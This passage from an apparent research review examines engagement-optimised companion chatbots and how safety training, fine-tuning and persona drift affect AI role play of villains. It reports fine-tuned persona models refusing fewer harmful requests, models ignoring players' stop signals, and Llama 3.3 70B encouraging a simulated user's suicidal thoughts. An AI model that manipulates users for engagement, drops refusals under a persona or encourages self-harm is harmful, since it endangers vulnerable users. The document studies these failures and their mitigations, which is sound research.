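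California's legislature considered rules that came closer to regulating the training objective. An early draft of SB 243 would have required operators to take reasonable steps to keep chatbots from encouraging increased engagement, but the final law omits this. A second bill, AB 1064, would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that could foreseeably put engagement ahead of specified safety limits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, saying that its broad restrictions might keep minors from using such tools at all. The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use manipulative techniques or exploit vulnerabilities such as age in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The ban could cover a chatbot that behaves like the one Williams and colleagues trained, but it doesn't restrict which signals a developer may reward.

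### The case for engagement signals, and how to correct them

Engagement signals record what people choose without instructions, and they cover far more people than any panel of annotators. They also reflect users' own taste, which often differs from trained writers'. Zhu and colleagues found that a judge predicted a role player's ratings better when it could see the player's next message, so behavior contains information about quality. Chai's results suggest that combining signals helps, since the signal that required a user both to continue and not to retry gave the best retention.

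One possible correction is to ask users a day or a week later whether they were glad they spent the time. This would catch some of the regret that a thumbs-up misses. But one rating might cover 300 replies without showing which ones mattered, and users who have quit won't answer. If the 70 users who remain give an average of 4 out of 5 and the 30 who quit would have given 2, the company sees 4.0 when the true average is 3.4. Retention is also a delayed signal, but a company that rewards it counts a dependent user as a success.

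A company could also stop rewarding continuation after, say, an hour of chatting in a day. Chai's rule covers only the next two messages, but it applies to every reply, so its effect adds up over an evening. A limit would therefore have to apply to the session rather than to a single reply.

Companies could report results separately for groups such as their heaviest users. If an update makes 98% of users 1% more satisfied and the other 2% of users 30% less satisfied, average satisfaction still rises by about 0.4%.

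Hiding users' profiles and past conversations from the model during training would make it harder to target vulnerable users, although the current message may reveal just as much. Developers could also leave vulnerable users' feedback out of training, if they can identify those users. That would remove the reward for exploiting them, but they would still be exposed to any habits the model learned from other users.

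## Playing villains: character fidelity against safety training

Developers train models not to manipulate or threaten users, which may also make them worse at playing characters who manipulate and threaten each other. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Moral RolePlay, a benchmark that measures how faithfully models play characters ranging from heroes to villains.

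### Eight hundred characters

The scenes come from CoSER, a collection based on novels. Gemini 2.5 Pro assigned each character one of four moral levels and several traits from a list of 77. The researchers drew a test set of 800 characters, 200 from each level, from the full dataset of 54,591 portrayals. The last column of the table shows the average score across the models they tested.

| Level | Description | Share of full dataset | Fidelity |
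|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Moral paragons | Virtuous and selfless, like Jean Valjean | 23.6% | 3.21 |
| 2. Flawed but good | Well-meaning, with faults or doubtful methods | 46.3% | 3.14 |
| 3. Egoists | Put their own interests first | 27.5% | 2.71 |
| 4. Villains | Set out to harm others, like Joffrey Baratheon | 2.6% | 2.62 |

A model receives a character profile, a scene and an instruction to perform as an expert actor. An LLM judge then lists every inconsistency with the profile and gives each a severity from 1 to 5. The score is

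S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1D_m + 0.15T,

where D is the sum of the deductions, D_m the largest single one, and T the number of turns the character speaks.

In one scene, Maeve, a scheming fairy queen, tries to get into the tower of Erawan, a paranoid king. GLM-4.6 wrote a tense battle of wits, and the judge made one 4-point deduction for Maeve. Her score is 5 − 2 − 0.4 = 2.6, plus 0.15 for each turn. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match in which Maeve snarls and gives away a valuable secret. After deductions of 5 and 3 points, her score is 0.5, plus the same bonus for each turn.

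Scores fall by an average of 0.59 from heroes to villains. That drop could reflect a little over one extra deduction point per character or four fewer turns, and Yi and colleagues don't report whether villains speak less than heroes. Most of the drop comes between the second and third levels, so models have trouble playing selfish characters, not just malicious ones. Letting models reason first made no useful difference.

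### Are deceitful characters the hardest?

Yi and colleagues conclude that models struggle most with traits such as "deceitful" and "manipulative", which conflict with safety training. Negative traits do have a higher average penalty (3.41) than positive ones (3.16), where higher is worse. But villains have most of the negative traits and score worse overall, so this comparison largely reflects the difference between levels. Comparing traits within one level gives a different result.

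| Trait | Flawed but good | Egoists | Villains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal | 3.42 | 3.59 | 3.74 |
| Selfish | 3.26 | 3.44 | 3.52 |
| Ambitious | 3.03 | 3.33 | 3.51 |
| Manipulative | 3.06 | 3.42 | 3.39 |
| Cruel | – | 3.46 | 3.33 |

Loyal characters have a higher penalty than manipulative ones at every level where both occur. Only 23 of the villains are loyal, so their exact penalty is uncertain, but cruelty and manipulation do not have the highest penalties among villains. "Deceitful", at 3.54, is close to "ambitious". Loyal villains may be hard to write because they have to care about one person while harming others.

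The villain scores also have almost no correlation with general chat rankings. The rank correlation with LMArena scores is about −0.02 across the 18 models on the villain leaderboard. GLM-4.6 came first for villains and tenth on LMArena, while Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning came fourteenth for villains and shared first place on LMArena. However, all 18 are strong models with similar LMArena scores, which makes a correlation hard to detect. Under the usual Elo formula, the highest-rated would beat the lowest-rated only about 60% of the time.

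Yi and colleagues say that scores for playing villains drop most in models with strong safety training, and give the Claude family as their example. They didn't measure how much safety training each model had. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.75 points lower on villains than on heroes, but Grok 4 Fast, which does not have Claude's reputation for caution, scored 0.72 points lower.

### How a reward could soften a villain

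In most safety training, the model speaks as itself, and annotators reject lies because they may deceive a real user. When a villain tells another character the same lie in a story, it deceives nobody outside the story, but a reward model that scores the response without the prompt gives both lies the same low score. A reward model that also takes the prompt as input could learn to score them differently if its training data include villains' lies that annotators preferred.

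Even a small penalty on deceit could change a character. Suppose a policy starts out equally likely to have Maeve lie smoothly or shout a threat, and the reward model scores the lie 0.2 lower. At the KL-penalized optimum with β = 0.1, the threat becomes e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as the lie, so Maeve shouts in 88% of stories and becomes a bully instead of a schemer, even though the model never refuses. Yi and colleagues suspect that something similar happened in the shouting match, because safety training may penalize deceptive language more than ordinary aggression.

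A shortage of villains in the training data is another possible explanation. Only 2.6% of the portrayals in the full dataset are villains. But egoists are more common in the dataset than moral paragons and still score half a point lower. If other fiction has a similar mix, scarcity doesn't explain the largest fall in scores.

The judge model might also be biased against villains. Yi and colleagues don't name their judge or report a check against human ratings. Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*. They tested five open models on 106 moral and 105 immoral characters with profiles of similar length and detail. On CoSER's 100-point scale, groups made up mostly of immoral characters scored 6 to 9 points lower than the others. People who rated samples from two of the models on a five-point scale also rated the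 moral characters higher, by 3.19 to 2.69 for one model and 3.63 to 3.39 for the other. Only one person rated each sample, so this is a modest check.

The researchers also rewrote moral profiles as immoral ones and vice versa. Qwen3-235B's score fell from 38.1 to 15.9 when moral characters were made immoral, but rose only from 29.7 to 33.1 when immoral characters were made moral. The change in morality can't explain the whole drop, because the rewritten villains scored far below the original villains. Some of it must come from the rewriting itself, perhaps because the new profiles were less coherent.

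Their most useful experiment compares successive checkpoints of OLMo 3.1 32B, with GPT-4o as the judge throughout. Each group has three characters, and "immoral" groups have at least two immoral ones.

| Checkpoint | Overall, moral | Overall, immoral | Fidelity to profile, moral | Fidelity to profile, immoral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 19.7 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 13.4 |
| After DPO | 25.4 | 17.8 | 16.7 | 7.0 |
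| After RLVR | 26.8 | 20.3 | 15.2 | 7.6 |

Preference training improved the immoral groups' overall scores but nearly halved their fidelity to their profiles. The moral groups' fidelity barely changed. A constant judge bias against villains would have lowered their scores at every checkpoint, so it doesn't easily explain why the gap in fidelity grew from 2.4 to 9.7 points.

This is good evidence that preference training weakens the portrayal of villains. It is weaker evidence about safety training, because DPO also teaches general helpfulness and style. Repeating the DPO stage without its safety-related pairs would help separate these effects. The result also does not explain the overall gap that existed after SFT, which may come from safety examples in the SFT data or from the difficulty of writing conflict and deceit.

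### When good conduct is in character

Some apparent failures of role play depend on what the researchers expect a character to want. *RoleCDE* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on nearly 24,000 dilemmas in which a character's values conflict with ethical ones. Only five models sided with the character more than half the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 13% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 59%.

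But most of these characters aren't villains. One is a trade compliance officer who must decide whether to report a small violation that could delay an urgent shipment. GPT-4o generated the "character's values" to oppose the ethical choice. Many real compliance officers would report the violation, so a model that reports it may be playing the part well.

Lai and colleagues then used DPO to train models to prefer the choice that fits the character's values over the ethical choice. The trained models made that choice more often, and their scores in mathematics and general knowledge changed little. The main results include no test of whether the models became more willing to help with harmful requests.

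### What immersion can do to refusals

In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 95 copies of Llama-3-8B, each to play a different character, and gave them harmful requests from a standard safety benchmark. The original model refused 98% of these requests, and the fine-tuned copies refused 75% on average. The title refers to Po, the hero of *Kung Fu Panda*, whose playful voice appeared in a harmful answer.

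Refusal rates varied widely by character. The copy trained to play Queen Catherine refused 94% of harmful requests, compared with 89% for the Stephen Hawking copy, 45% for Gaston and 24% for Freddy Krueger. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the data are harmless and unrelated to role play, in this case mathematics, sentiment and code. This effect may explain part of the average fall in refusals, but it doesn't easily explain why the Krueger copy became so much less safe than the Hawking copy.

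These copies learned by imitation, so the experiment doesn't show what a reward for immersion would do, but there is reason to expect a similar problem. If a judge gives higher scores for staying in character, and no training example rewards stopping, training gives the policy no signal about when to stop.

A model can also move away from its usual assistant persona without any fine-tuning. For *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations, or internal values, of three open models as they played 275 roles. They subtracted the average activations for these roles from the average for the models' normal behavior. The difference is a direction in activation space, with consultants and reviewers near the assistant end and bards, ghosts and tricksters near the other.

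The researchers then had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed near the assistant end when discussing code, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical talk about AI. Requests to write in a particular author's voice could also move them away. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites earlier work that found significant drift within eight rounds when an older Llama model talked to itself.

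The latest user message mattered most to where the next reply fell along the axis, explaining 53% to 77% of the variation, so "drift" is a misleading term if it suggests a slow slide. The message explained only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. Distance from the assistant persona isn't dangerous in itself. The angel and demon roles were about equally far away, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Across all roles, the correlation between distance and the rate of harmful answers was 0.39 to 0.52, so distance explains roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in that rate.

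In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B moved steadily away from its assistant persona and eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. A judge that scored only immersion or warmth might have rated many of the replies that led to this highly.

### When should a character stop?

Whether a character should break role depends on who is asking and why. *Deep Persona* (2026) describes a simulated patient named Sarah, who is programmed to stay in role. When a clinician asks directly about suicidal thoughts, she replies, "What kind of question is that?" That answer is useful in a clinical simulation, where the user knows Sarah is invented. But if a player in real distress tells a villain that they want to die, an equally convincing in-character reply could do serious harm.

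Developers' published rules try to separate these cases. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behavior. The 2025 versions of the Spec set many limits by type of content. They prohibit sexual content involving minors even in fiction, but allow extreme gore where a creative context makes it appropriate. Rules added in December 2025 also prohibit immersive romantic role play with teenage users, even when they present it as fiction.

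Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude relies more on judgement. Its honesty rules apply to sincere assertions, so Claude isn't lying when it plays a character who lies in a role play the user set up. The constitution compares Claude to an actor whose own values stay the same from part to part. By default, Claude must still say that it is an AI when someone sincerely wants to know, and it must direct users to emergency help when a life is at risk, even if a company has given it another persona.

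Both sets of rules allow a convincing villain. To apply them, a reward model would need information about the user's age, what the user agreed to, and whether a question comes from the player or the player's character.

### Scoring the villain and the stop signal separately

*RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) sets four separate requirements for a villain in a game. The villain must stay menacing, stay in character, respect the player's safety signals, and keep its intensity suitable for the genre. GPT-5-mini plays the users and rates each reply on every requirement as full adherence, a partial violation or a clear breach. Each model tested has 240 conversations of eight turns.

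The models failed in opposite ways. Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 31B overrode players' safety signals, while Claude Haiku 4.5 broke character. Averaging the scores for menace and for respecting a request to stop would hide this difference. A villain that scores 1 for menace and 0 for respecting the request averages 0.5, and so does one with the reverse scores. A developer who saw only the average couldn't tell which one needs to learn when to stop and which needs to learn when to continue.

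Zhao and colleagues also measure role play and safety separately, and their training method, SaRFT, tries to protect both:

1. For each training reply, they measure how much more likely the model is to write it when the prompt includes the character's profile.
2. They repeat the measurement with unsafe instructions added to the profile.
3. If the second increase is larger, they mark the reply as risky.
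4. The model learns from all the replies, but a KL penalty keeps it close to the original model on the risky ones.

The method marked 40% of Freddy Krueger's replies as risky and 20% of Stephen Hawking's. The next table gives averages for ten characters played by Llama-3-8B. ROSE is an existing safety method that works while the model generates text.

| Version | Role-play score | Harmful requests refused |
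|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21.5 | 95% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 26.6 | 73% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning with ROSE | 23.7 | 94% |
| SaRFT | 26.9 | 87% |

ROSE restores safety but loses more than half of the gain in role play, so it mostly exchanges one for the other. SaRFT reduces the trade-off, because it keeps the whole gain and recovers about 64% of the lost refusals. It recovered about 82% for a Qwen model and 56% for a Gemma model. But the role-play score counts words shared with reference replies, and the safety score covers harmful requests outside any story, so neither score would clearly show whether Krueger had become less frightening in a scene.

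Lu and colleagues act on the model's activations directly. If v is the assistant direction, scaled to length 1, and h the model's current state, they apply

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

The term ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far the state lies towards the assistant end, and τ is the lowest value allowed. If τ is 3 and the state is at 1, the formula adds 2v to bring it to 3. A state already at 4 doesn't change. On prompts that use a persona as cover for harmful requests, this method cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores for mathematics, knowledge, instruction following or emotional intelligence.

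The researchers did not test how well the adjusted models played characters. Bards and tricksters lie at the far end of the axis from the assistant, so keeping a model near the assistant end would probably make it worse at playing villains too. The method is better suited to an assistant that should never leave its usual persona than to a game that needs a convincing demon.

Jun and colleagues do the reverse and strengthen the villain. Their method runs the model twice for each word, once with the full profile and once with a version that leaves out the immoral parts. If z_full and z_clean are the log-probabilities of a word in the two runs, its new score is

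z_full + α(z_full − z_clean).

With α = 1, a word that scores −2 with the full profile and −4 with the clean one rises to 0, while a word that scores −1 with both stays at −1. The first word was less likely than the second and is now more likely, because its score depends on the character's immorality.

For Qwen3-8B, this raised the immoral groups' fidelity to their profiles from 6.4 to 14.4, and human raters also gave those groups higher marks. The moral groups' overall scores rose slightly for Qwen3-8B and fell slightly for Mistral Small. If GPT-4o, the judge, just disliked wicked behavior, more wicked behavior should have lowered the immoral groups' scores.

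A separate safety model, Llama Guard 4, flagged 0.30% of the immoral characters' lines before the change and 0.69% afterwards. Jun and colleagues call the increase marginal, but the rate more than doubled, from about one line in 300 to two. The method therefore greatly improves fidelity but makes the characters somewhat less safe. It is unclear how much harm the flagged lines would do, because the test conversations were between models, with no player who might need the villain to stop.
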